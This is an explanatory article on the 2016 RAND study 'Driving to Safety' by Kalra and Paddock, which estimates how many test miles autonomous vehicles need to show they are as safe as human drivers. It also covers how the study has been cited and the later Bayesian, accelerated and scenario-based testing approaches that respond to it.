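# Journal publication and academic reception of Kalra and Paddock's "Driving to Safety"

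## What the 2016 article calculated and how it has been cited

*Driving to Safety* (2016) is a statistical study of self-driving vehicles by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such vehicles would have to drive before anyone could show, from their road record alone, that they are as safe as human drivers. For deaths, the required distance ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. No fleet of the time could drive that far before the vehicles went on sale, so they concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Researchers still cite the study ten years later. Those who have tried to get around its result have mostly used evidence gathered before road testing, replaced ordinary miles with accelerated or scenario-based tests,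 or corrected the comparison with human drivers.

The study came out twice under the same title. The RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (2016), is 15 pages long. RAND announced it on 12 April 2016 with a release titled *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016). The 2016 article is the peer-reviewed version, published in *Transportation Research Part A: Policy and Practice*. The journal received the manuscript on 22 March, three weeks before RAND's announcement. It accepted a revised version on 6 September, put it online on 23 September and printed it in December (volume 94, pages 182–193).

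Kalra was a senior information scientist at RAND and codirected its centre for decision making under uncertainty. Paddock was a senior statistician whose specialities included Bayesian methods. The study does not use these methods, but some of its critics later did. Kalra and Paddock disclosed in the article's conflict-of-interest statement that Kalra's spouse was a Principal Engineer on Google's driverless car project during the work and at publication. They stated that neither the spouse nor Google influenced the work.

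### Why a million clean miles prove little

Kalra and Paddock use "failure" to mean a death, an injury or a crash, depending on which they are counting. A failure rate is the number of failures per mile, which they usually give per 100 million miles because the per-mile figure is so small. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, which gives the study's main human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rates for reported injuries and reported crashes are 77 and 190. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, so Kalra and Paddock also plotted higher estimates of 103 and 382.

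Kalra and Paddock compared this with the largest record they had, which came from Google's fleet. The fleet, which had 55 vehicles by 2016, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Two of the crashes involved injuries and none involved a death. A team at Virginia Tech had already compared that record with human driving and found that Google's cars might have fewer crashes that damage only property, but the team could not draw any conclusions about injuries or deaths.

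Human drivers have about one death per 92 million miles, so they would be expected to have 0.014 deaths over 1.3 million miles. Almost any fleet, safe or unsafe, would record zero deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock then asked how many miles would be enough, and split the problem into three calculations.

### Driving without a single failure

Suppose the vehicles never fail during the test. Let F be the failure rate per mile, so that R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through any one mile without a failure. If what happens in one mile does not affect the next, the chance of n clean miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. A bad fleet can have a lucky run, but the longer the run, the less plausible luck becomes as an explanation. The authors fix the chance of such luck at 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solve for the number of miles:

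n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 95% and F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. Because F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, so at 95% confidence n is about 3 divided by the failure rate.

The 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound over many repetitions, not the probability that the fleet is safe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that an unsafe fleet, one whose true failure rate is above the bound, would have at most a 5% chance of driving that many miles without a failure.

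The mathematics does not require a 95% confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components. At 50% the formula gives about 64 million miles, and at 99% about 422 million. Paddock made the same point in an interview for Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles*, saying that how much data is enough depends on "how much uncertainty is the public willing to accept".

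Kalra and Paddock present 275 million miles as a lower bound because it assumes that no one dies during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. For more common events, the same formula gives distances that a developer could drive, 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. But a test fleet will certainly have some crashes, so the assumption of no events is least realistic for these more common ones.

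### Measuring the rate

Real vehicles will fail, and then the tester has to estimate a rate. If a fleet has x failures in n miles, the estimate is x/n. Counts of rare, independent events scatter around their average by roughly the square root of the count. A 95% confidence interval therefore stretches about 1.96√x to either side, which as a share of the count is 1.96/√x. To pin the rate down to within a fraction δ of itself, the tester needs

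x = (1.96 / δ)² failures, and n = x / λ miles,

where λ is the failure rate one assumes before starting. For a precision of 20%, x is 96. At the human benchmark, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate.

The number of deaths is perhaps more informative than the number of miles. A developer whose fleet was exactly as safe as human drivers could estimate its death rate to within 20% after the fleet had killed about 96 people. Halving the margin of error quadruples the deaths and miles required, so a 10% margin takes 384 deaths and 35 billion miles, and a 5% margin takes more than 1,500 deaths and about 141 billion miles. Safer vehicles also take longer to measure, because a fleet with half the death rate must drive twice as far to reach the same number of deaths.

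### Showing that the vehicles beat human drivers

Most people care about whether autonomous vehicles fail less often than human drivers. To test this, Kalra and Paddock start from the assumption that the vehicles are no better than human drivers, and reject it only if the 95% upper bound on the measured failure rate is below the human benchmark. The test does not require a failure-free run or a precise estimate of the rate.

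How far the fleet must drive depends on how much better it really is, which nobody knows in advance. In their example the authors assume a 20% improvement, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, an assumption that later critics dispute. The miles needed are

n = λ₁ × (z₁ + z₂)² / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

where λ₀ is the human benchmark, λ₁ is the vehicles' assumed true rate, z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ depends on the power of the test. Power is the probability that the test detects an improvement that really exists. A confidence level guards against approving vehicles that are no better than people. Power guards against the opposite mistake, failing to recognise better ones, which the authors say could delay a useful technology and prolong the risks of human driving.

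With z₂ set to zero, the formula gives about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the improved fleet about 43, which is roughly the highest count that passes the test. The actual count will exceed 43 by chance about half the time, so a fleet that is truly 20% better has only about a 50% chance of passing (50% power). Raising the power to 80% (z₂ = 0.842) requires 11.3 billion miles, over which the fleet would be expected to cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124.

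The required mileage depends heavily on the size of the improvement, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". This figure is the source of the "hundreds of billions" in their abstract.

The formula is unreliable for large improvements. It uses a normal curve to approximate the distribution of failure counts, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. At 80% power, the expected count falls below 30 once the improvement exceeds about 31%. At a 90% improvement, the formula gives about 70 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million miles to pass at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's graph therefore understates the miles needed for large improvements, but their 20%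 example, with 99 expected deaths, is unaffected.

### The results side by side

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the benchmark | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
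| A rate below the benchmark, if the true rate is 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The number of failures is the same across each row of the table (none, 96 or about 99), but the distance differs because injuries and crashes happen 70 to 175 times as often as deaths. Google's 1.3 million miles were fewer than the shortest distance in the table.

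The estimates in years assume a fleet of 100 vehicles driving 24 hours a day, every day of the year, at an average of 25 miles an hour, for a total of 21.9 million miles a year. This was larger than any fleet Kalra and Paddock knew of in 2016. A fleet ten times the size would drive the required miles in a tenth of the time. The estimates in years have therefore become dated as the industry has developed, but the required miles change only with the benchmark, the assumed improvement or the statistical standard.

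Kalra and Paddock describe the test as demonstrating that the vehicles' rate is 20% better than the human rate. The result is worded differently in the last row of the table because passing the test would show only that the vehicles' rate is below the human benchmark by some unknown amount. The 20% is what the tester assumes the true difference to be in order to plan the length of the test.

### What the authors concluded

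In their best-known sentence, Kalra and Paddock wrote that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". The claim is limited to proving safety before the vehicles go on sale, with miles of ordinary driving as the only evidence. They thought that statistical comparison could probably settle crash rates, though it might take years. For deaths and injuries, they called for supplementing road testing with other methods, and listed accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of particular scenarios and behaviours, pilot studies, and focused testing of hardware and software.

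Kalra and Paddock also allowed that a different policy question might need fewer miles. If regulators expected the vehicles to be better than human drivers but would accept ones that were at most slightly worse, they could use a "non-inferiority" test of the kind used in medicine. "Driving to Safety" gives no mileage for such a test. With an arbitrary tolerance of 10% and the other assumptions of the 11-billion-mile example unchanged, the same formula gives about 5 billion miles, which is less than half as many but still far out of reach for a fleet of 100.

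Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain at release even with better methods, and much of their conclusion is about how to govern under it. They proposed pilot studies before wide deployment, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also proposed adaptive regulation, designed from the start to generate evidence, review it on a schedule (for instance, through safety boards), and change the safety requirements accordingly. One precedent they cited comes from the licensing of new drugs.

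Much of this was lost immediately. On the day of the release, Fortune (2016) reported that self-driving cars "can't be tested enough hours to determine their safety", which turns a finding about one method of testing cars before their release into a claim about testing in general. RAND's own headline had at least kept the word "test-driven".

### What changed between the report and the article

The formulas, worked examples and results table are the same in both versions, and Kalra and Paddock still call the journal article "this report" in places. Peer review led to two additions that affect how the numbers should be used.

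"Driving to Safety" includes a short paragraph about vehicles that change during the test. The formulas assume a constant failure rate, but developers fix problems found in testing, so the vehicle changes over a multiyear programme. Kalra and Paddock hope it will improve, and say that proving its safety may then take even more miles, though they do not calculate how many. On the strictest view, each major software release would reset the mileage count to zero, and a test lasting decades would never finish. On a looser view, earlier miles provide some evidence about a later version that shares most of the same design, but it is hard to determine how much.

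The other addition is a footnote requiring the test miles to cover the full range of climate, terrain and congestion in which people drive, in the same proportions. If a tenth of human miles are in snow, a tenth of the test miles must be too. A fleet could drive 275 million miles in fair weather alone without meeting this condition. Both versions apply the national figures only to fully autonomous vehicles, which can drive wherever and whenever a person can. For vehicles that can drive only in some places or conditions, Kalra and Paddock would use the same formulas with a different benchmark.

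### Who cites the study, and for what

EconPapers, an online index of economics literature, listed 60 citations of the article on a page dated 1 April 2026. This count is best treated as a minimum, because it excludes citations of the RAND report and because an economics index has poor coverage of engineering papers, which account for much of the recent citing. The article and the report are also hard to tell apart in citations, because they share authors, year and title, and writers often say "the RAND study" whichever one they cite.

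The article appeared in a transport policy journal, but many of the works that cited it in 2025 and 2026 are about how to build tests. *SafeGen* (2026), *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation* (2026) and *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) are all about generating dangerous traffic situations. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) surveys the differences between simulated and real tests, and *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) examines what scenario tests can prove. The study is a convenient starting point for such work because it shows that driving enough test miles is impractical, which is a reason to look for other methods. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) makes the usual argument that accumulating road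 miles directly is impractical and that scenario-based assessment has become the dominant response.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite the article for a narrower point, that sampling ordinary traffic is inefficient because dangerous moments are so rare. For the claim that a meaningful evaluation takes billions of miles, they cite a 2023 paper in *Nature* instead. Researchers can now cite other papers for this idea, which is another reason why a citation count is only a rough guide to influence. The count also doesn't measure agreement, because it includes papers that repeat the headline result in their introductions, papers that rework the statistics and papers that get the result wrong.

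Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, cite the 11-billion-mile figure without some of its conditions. They attribute to Kalra and Paddock the view that "it is not necessary" to drive some 11 billion miles to reach 95% confidence in a 20% safety advantage over human drivers. The "not" reverses the finding and is presumably a slip, since the rest of the passage treats 11 billion miles as a requirement that Waymo, the robotaxi company, is far from meeting. The passage omits the 80% power, although at 50% power the figure would be 5 billion miles. It also omits the restriction to deaths. For crashes the figure would be 65 million miles, yet the same paragraph compares 11 billion with Waymo's mileage of a little over 40 million. Finally, the passage treats the 20% advantage as the thing to be proved, whereas Kalra and Paddock assumed it.

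Chen and colleagues make a similar arithmetical error when they give an upper bound of roughly 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles for Waymo's 7.14 million miles without a death. Three divided by 7.14 million is about 42 per 100 million, so their bound is too low by a factor of 100. The correct bound is nearly 40 times the human rate, which is consistent with their conclusion that answering the question needs hundreds of millions more miles. A bound of 0.42 would contradict that conclusion, because it would mean Waymo had already shown a death rate well below the human benchmark.

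Zhao and colleagues, who call the work "highly-cited" in their abstract, adopt its questions and its assumption of a constant failure rate, partly so that the two sets of results can be compared. They object that the classical method requires the same 275 million miles for a vehicle with a separately verified emergency-stop system as for one about which nothing is known. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, takes such knowledge into account while assuming the least favourable beliefs consistent with it.

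## Bayesian responses that use evidence from before the road test

Before a carmaker starts road testing, its engineers have already reviewed the design, verified parts of the software and driven the car in simulation. Kalra and Paddock's formulas use none of this evidence. That was the main objection Zhao, Robu and colleagues made in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and the 2020 paper by the same five researchers extends it. They work on software reliability at Heriot-Watt University and City, University of London, and their method grew out of assessing systems such as those that protect nuclear plants.

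### What a prior adds

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before anyone sees the road-test data. Bayes' theorem then shifts probability toward the rates that make the observed record more likely. The result is a probability that the fleet's failure rate is below some bound. Classical confidence is not such a probability, but Zhao and colleagues still compare the mileages from the two methods because people make decisions based on either kind of "confidence".

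A full prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. The usual shortcut is to pick a convenient mathematical curve. With many failures, the choice of curve hardly matters because the data outweigh it. After 43 deaths, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, two standard "neutral" curves that contain no information about the car, require 6.40 and 6.33 billion miles for the same claim. With no deaths, the choice matters a lot. The uniform prior reproduces the classical 275 million miles almost exactly, while the Jeffreys prior requires only about 176 million (neither paper states this figure, but it follows from the same model). An assessor could therefore shorten the test by about 100 million miles by switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior.

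### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less:

- a goal ε, the failure rate that the developers were aiming for
- a prior confidence θ that the true rate is at or below ε
- a floor p_l, below which the rate cannot be

In the main example, ε is a hundredth of the human benchmark p, or 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles. The floor is one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines will occasionally fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these three statements. The method finds the prior that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim, which here is that the death rate is no higher than p.

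If the fleet has had no deaths, the worst prior is easy to work out. The assessor has put probability θ on rates at or below ε. Of those rates, ε itself makes a clean record least likely, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. The remaining 1 − θ belongs to rates above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all just above p, the unacceptable rate that is most compatible with a clean record. Only two points are left, and n clean miles multiply the odds in favour of the good one by about e^((p − ε)n). Setting the final odds to c/(1 − c), where c is the required confidence, gives

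n ≈ ln[(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ)] / (p − ε)

At θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the road test only has to roughly double them, which takes 69 million miles. At θ = 0.1, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report these two results. The other rows below come from putting other values into their formula.

| Prior confidence that the fleet is 100 times safer than people | Factor by which the odds must grow | Miles without a death |
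|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4.75 | 144 million |
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 1 | 0 |

The Bayesian and classical requirements are equal when θ is about 49%, another value that the papers do not calculate. Below that, the conservative Bayesian method requires more test driving than the classical one.

Weakening the goal adds fewer miles than one might expect. With θ still at 90%, the test requires 76 million miles if the goal is to be ten times better than human drivers, and 137 million if the goal is to be twice as good. A developer who cannot defend "a hundred times safer" could therefore defend a much weaker goal and keep most of the reduction in required miles.

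The method cannot support any claim stricter than ε, however far the fleet drives, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower. It also needs more miles than the classical method for claims just above ε, which at θ = 0.9 means up to about a third above it. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for a bound on the death rate differs from the worst prior for the expected death rate, and that using one in place of the other gives answers that are too optimistic.

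### After a death

The results are very different once the fleet has killed someone. For 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues report that the conservative method needs 78.9 billion miles, compared with 4.97 billion for the classical method. They defend the gap as in the interest of public safety.

The classical and Bayesian figures in this comparison are for different claims. The 4.97 billion miles is the distance Kalra and Paddock's test needs, at 50% power, to show that the rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when the true rate is 0.872. The Bayesian figures are for showing that the rate is below 0.872, which is harder. A second example, with one death, has the same mismatch. Its classical figure of 243 million miles is also plainly wrong, because it is lower than the 275 million required of a fleet with no deaths. The normal approximation is inaccurate when the expected count is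 one. The second row of this table gives the classical requirement recalculated with the exact bound, for the same claim as the Bayesian rows.

| Method, at 95% confidence | 43 deaths, rate below 0.872 | 1 death, rate below 0.412 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, as Zhao and colleagues give it | 4.97 billion miles | 243 million |
| Classical, recalculated for the same claim | 6.4 billion | 1.15 billion |
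| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| Conservative, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

On equal terms the conservative method needs about 12 times the classical mileage after 43 deaths, and a little over 3 times after one. That is still a large gap, and most of it comes from the floor. Once there are deaths to explain, the good rate that explains them worst is the lowest one allowed, so the worst prior moves all of θ from ε down to p_l. For k deaths the requirement becomes

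n ≈ [k × ln(p / p_l) + ln(19/9)] / p

With the floor on the death rate, p_l, at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, each death adds about 1.8 billion miles to the required total. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹¹, which is still about a thousand times better than human drivers, cuts the total for 43 deaths from 78.9 billion miles to about 34 billion. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those two floors, so the 78.9 billion figure mostly reflects how little the assessor has committed to. A fleet with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles would have one twentieth of the human death rate, and ordinary statistics would have shown much earlier that it was safer than human drivers.

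A single death also eliminates the prior's reduction in required miles. If a fleet killed someone just after completing its 69 million fatality-free miles, it would need about 1.5 billion more by the same formula to regain 95% confidence that it matches human drivers. The classical method would require about 435 million miles in total.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a related sensitivity when assessing a safety monitor that decides whether the car should intervene. They keep θ at 0.9 and use the same numerical goal, but apply it per decision. When the assessor sets a floor only for the monitor's total failure rate, one failure permanently reduces the worst-case confidence to zero if the log shows whether it was a missed hazard or a false alarm. Confidence can recover if the log omits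 the type of failure, so leaving out detail can make a supposedly conservative assessment too optimistic.

### A new city or a new software version

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry over some of the miles driven on old software when a new version is released. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version, B, is no worse than the old version, A. The method again finds the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, but now over pairs of failure rates, one for each version. The same mathematics applies when a vehicle moves from city A to city B.

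Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, with θ = 0.9 as before. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing to support the claim that it matches human drivers. At φ = 99%, B needs about 19 million miles, and at φ = 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed.

This looks paradoxical, since A's record ought to help. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong belief that version A met the engineering goal, but has only the weaker belief, held with confidence φ, that B is no worse than A. Solving their formula for the break-even point shows that if φ is below about 95%, the assessor would do better to give B its own 90% prior and start again. A longer record for A cannot make up for a weak φ. When φ is 80%, B always needs at least about 160 million miles, and beyond a certain point more clean miles on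 A increase that requirement. This is because the worst prior includes a 20% chance that B is worse than A, which even an extremely good record for A cannot rule out.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use a prior for the new setting as well as a comparison with the old one. In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and they count traffic scenarios instead of miles. With 80% prior confidence in each season and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the number of winter scenarios grows.

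Insurers have the same problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, uses full priors and actual crashes, including 648 from Waymo's driverless operation in four cities. The model shares information between cities according to how similar their roads and traffic are. It predicts 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami (95% interval 0.045 to 11.3) and 0.98 for Denver (0.20 to 3.9).

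Jang had already narrowed those intervals by tightening the priors, after a standard choice gave intervals spanning several orders of magnitude. Both central predictions are far below the lowest rate in the four cities, 2.90 in Phoenix, probably because they leave out the effect of the main software version, which multiplies the model's baseline rate by about six. The conservative method is meant to avoid this kind of hidden influence. Jang also estimates that about twelve cities would be needed to show reliably that the similarity measure improves on a simpler one.

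### Where the 90% comes from

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million is only as reliable as the evidence for θ. An assessor who uses θ = 0.9 is already 90% sure that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the road test raises that to 95%. The test is also weak by itself, so nearly all the protection against approving a bad fleet comes from the prior. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would complete 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time, compared with 5% for 275 million miles.

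Zhao and colleagues reply that such evidence can exist. Many autonomous vehicles have a separate safety subsystem that can, for example, stop the car. It may be simple enough to verify by conventional methods, without relying on machine learning. An assessor could start from the share of similarly verified systems that later proved free of safety faults, lower it for doubts about the data, and raise it for failure-free simulation. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the method is useful when the answer is disappointing, because it shows which evidence is missing. But they concede that supporting beliefs as strong as those in their example still "requires investigation".

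The 2019 paper fitted reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's records of disengagements, in which the human safety driver takes over, and found them useful for planning tests. Zhao and colleagues warn against basing safety decisions on disengagements. Safety drivers intervene when they do not need to and miss dangers that happen to end well, and a falling rate of disengagements does not guarantee that the latest update was an improvement.

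Others who use the method are cautious about what it can achieve. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured safety arguments, adopts it but predicts that it will make testing feasible only if confidence is already relatively high. Strigini (2021), one of the five researchers, told an audience that one must consider all the evidence available before driving, "and even then, it may be very hard". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) write in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that the 69-million result "only confirms how hard the goal is". They doubt that a safety monitor solves the problem for ordinary cars, because dangerous situations in traffic can be hard to detect and a monitor's effectiveness depends on the particular vehicle.

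Expert confidence has also been badly wrong before. Bishop and colleagues cite the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5, whose control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Strigini (2025) shows why a small doubt matters. If engineers are 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, but it might otherwise be 1 in 100, the overall chance is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt.

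Salako and Muhammad recommend choosing θ with formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, like those used in nuclear risk assessment, but say that the evidence may not determine a unique value. Where several values are defensible, they advise checking how much the conclusion changes. Here, raising θ from 80% to 95% reduces the requirement from 144 million miles to none. For deaths, then, the objection largely succeeds. The method shows how much prior evidence a developer would need, but nobody has yet shown that a developer has it.

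### Smaller claims and dependent miles

Bishop and colleagues respond to the difficulty by replacing the claim about a long-run failure rate with a weaker one, that the fleet will have no mishap over a limited future period they call the confidence horizon. In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the system has no safety-relevant faults. If it does have a fault, the worst case is one triggered rarely enough to have stayed hidden so far but often enough to cause a mishap soon.

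With 92% prior confidence, a clean record supports 95% confidence in about five times as much future operation. A growing fleet reaches that amount sooner, so if vehicles enter service at a constant rate, one clean year supports about another year and a half. A company could therefore expand in stages, each justified by the last. But the longer the horizon, the more the claim depends on the prior. Reaching 95% confidence in a hundred times the past operation requires prior confidence of almost 95%.

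The scheme suits a mining truck or a factory vehicle better than a robotaxi. Bishop and colleagues do not think a car in ordinary traffic could plausibly be free of faults, so for such cars they use this version only as an approximation during early operation. A single mishap removes all the confidence. They consider this reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be alarming, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

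All of these calculations, like Kalra and Paddock's, assume that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt this by adding a probability that failures cluster, as they might if a sudden change in driving conditions causes a run of mistakes. If the system cannot be entirely free of faults, any such doubt means that clean miles raise the worst-case confidence at first and then lower it. This happens because even a good fleet with independent miles becomes less likely to have a clean record as the miles add up, whereas a fleet whose miles all succeed or fail together could easily have a very long one. The record could also be clean because the test conditions were too easy or nobody noticed the failures.

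A few failures can help because they rule out the possibility that every mile has the same outcome. Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 failure-free tests support a bound of about 1 failure in 21,000 tests at 99% confidence if the tests are certainly independent. A prior probability of 0.35% that failures cluster weakens the bound to 1 in 10. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to find evidence against such dependence before the road test begins, since more failure-free miles cannot provide it.

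## Accelerated, simulated and scenario-based testing in place of miles

Researchers using Bayesian methods try to shorten the road test. Others have tried to replace most of the miles with tests in which dangerous situations occur more often. Kalra and Paddock had recommended such tests, so most of this work builds on their 2016 article rather than disputing it.

### Why most miles carry little information

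Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, point out that Americans drive, on average, farther than the distance to the Sun for each fatal crash. (The lead author, Ding Zhao of the University of Michigan, is not the Zhao of the Bayesian papers.) A test fleet therefore spends nearly all its time in situations that a safe vehicle and an unsafe one would handle equally well.

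Simulation makes each test mile cheaper, but if crashes are as rare in the simulator as in real traffic, the tester needs just as many miles. If each simulated run has a probability p of ending in a crash, estimating p to within 20% at 95% confidence takes 96(1 − p)/p runs, or almost exactly 96/p when crashes are rare. This is Kalra and Paddock's precision formula with runs in place of miles, because the tester still has to see about 96 crashes.

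### Importance sampling

Importance sampling produces those crashes faster without losing track of how rare they are in reality. It works as follows:

1. Use recorded driving to model how often each situation x occurs on the road. Call this distribution f.
2. Choose another distribution, g, in which dangerous situations are more common, and draw the test situations from it.
3. Run the vehicle through each situation and record whether it crashes.
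4. Count each crash as f(x)/g(x) of a crash, then divide the total by the number of runs.

If a situation is 1,000 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true probability under f. The extra frequency and the weight cancel:

Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × crash(x) = Σ f(x) × crash(x) = p

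Here crash(x) is 1 if the vehicle crashes in situation x and 0 otherwise. The only formal condition is that g gives nonzero probability to every crash that can happen under f.

A toy example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how far the number of runs can fall. Each situation is described by a single number x drawn from a standard normal curve, and the vehicle crashes whenever x exceeds 4. The crash probability p is then about 3.2 in 100,000, and plain sampling needs about 3 million runs. If x is instead drawn from the same curve centred on 4, about half the runs end in a crash. Each crash is given a weight of e^(8 − 4x), which is about 1/3,000 at x = 4 and 1/160,000 at x = 5. About 430 runs then give the same precision, roughly 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

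Suppose the vehicle also crashes whenever the number is below −4, and the tester does not know this. The true crash probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. The sampler centred on 4 draws a number below −4 about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs, so after 430 runs it almost certainly gives an estimate near 3.2 in 100,000, with a margin of about 20%. This is about half the true probability, and the tester cannot tell from the narrow interval that it is wrong. The method is still formally unbiased, because the one run in 1.6 quadrillion that draws a number below −4 would count as about 50 billion crashes.

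A tester who knows about both regions can centre half the runs on each, and 430 runs are again enough. Otherwise, the tester can hedge by drawing a tenth of the runs from the ordinary distribution. Crashes below −4 will then appear eventually, but estimating the total to within 20% takes about 7.6 million runs, five times as many as plain sampling. Importance sampling is therefore fast only for failures that the tester, or the algorithm choosing g, can predict.

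### Lane changes and car following

Ding Zhao's group was among the first to apply this method to automated vehicles. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) do not cite Kalra and Paddock, but they start from federal crash statistics for the same year, 2013, and reach the same conclusion about road testing. Their data came from 98 specially equipped cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which recorded 403,581 lane changes by other vehicles. They kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap between the two vehicles was closing and described each by the other vehicle's speed, the size of the gap and the time to collision.

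The test vehicle was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system based on a 2011 Volvo's. To choose g, the researchers simulated 500 lane changes, shifted the distribution toward those that had ended in crashes, and repeated the process. Estimating the crash rate took about 4,000 miles of accelerated driving, instead of the 47.1 million miles that ordinary simulated driving would have required.

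Importance sampling accounts for only part of this saving. The accelerated test also skips the uneventful driving between closing lane changes, which happen about once every 7.6 miles. For conflicts, in which the test car comes too close to the other car without necessarily hitting it, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The miles fell by a factor of about 2,800, so most of the saving for conflicts came from skipping uneventful driving.

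Accelerated testing is harder for car following because the car in front can change its speed at every moment. Using 163,332 recorded episodes, Zhao and colleagues modelled the front car's acceleration as changing randomly every 0.3 seconds. As a baseline, they drew the accelerations evenly from a wide range. A million runs gave no usable crash rate, because the speed changes mostly cancelled out and the car behind easily avoided a collision. They then calculated the most probable sequence of accelerations leading to a crash and shifted the random draws toward it. This reduced the required runs from 430 million to 3,840. In a typical crash, the front car speeds up, the test car accelerates to catch up, and the front car brakes hard. The standard European crash-avoidance tests of the time did not include this manoeuvre.

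The group summarised its car-following results as a 300- to 100,000-fold reduction. The low end is for conflicts and the high end for crashes and injuries, because the reduction is larger for rarer events.

### Dense reinforcement learning

A full drive involves many vehicles, each making many choices. Its weight is the product of f/g over all those choices, so even small departures from natural behaviour can multiply into weights that vary too much to be useful. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues avoided this by letting nearly all the simulated vehicles drive naturally. Only a selected vehicle at a selected moment makes a dangerous move, with a probability that a neural network has learned, and f/g is 1 for every other choice.

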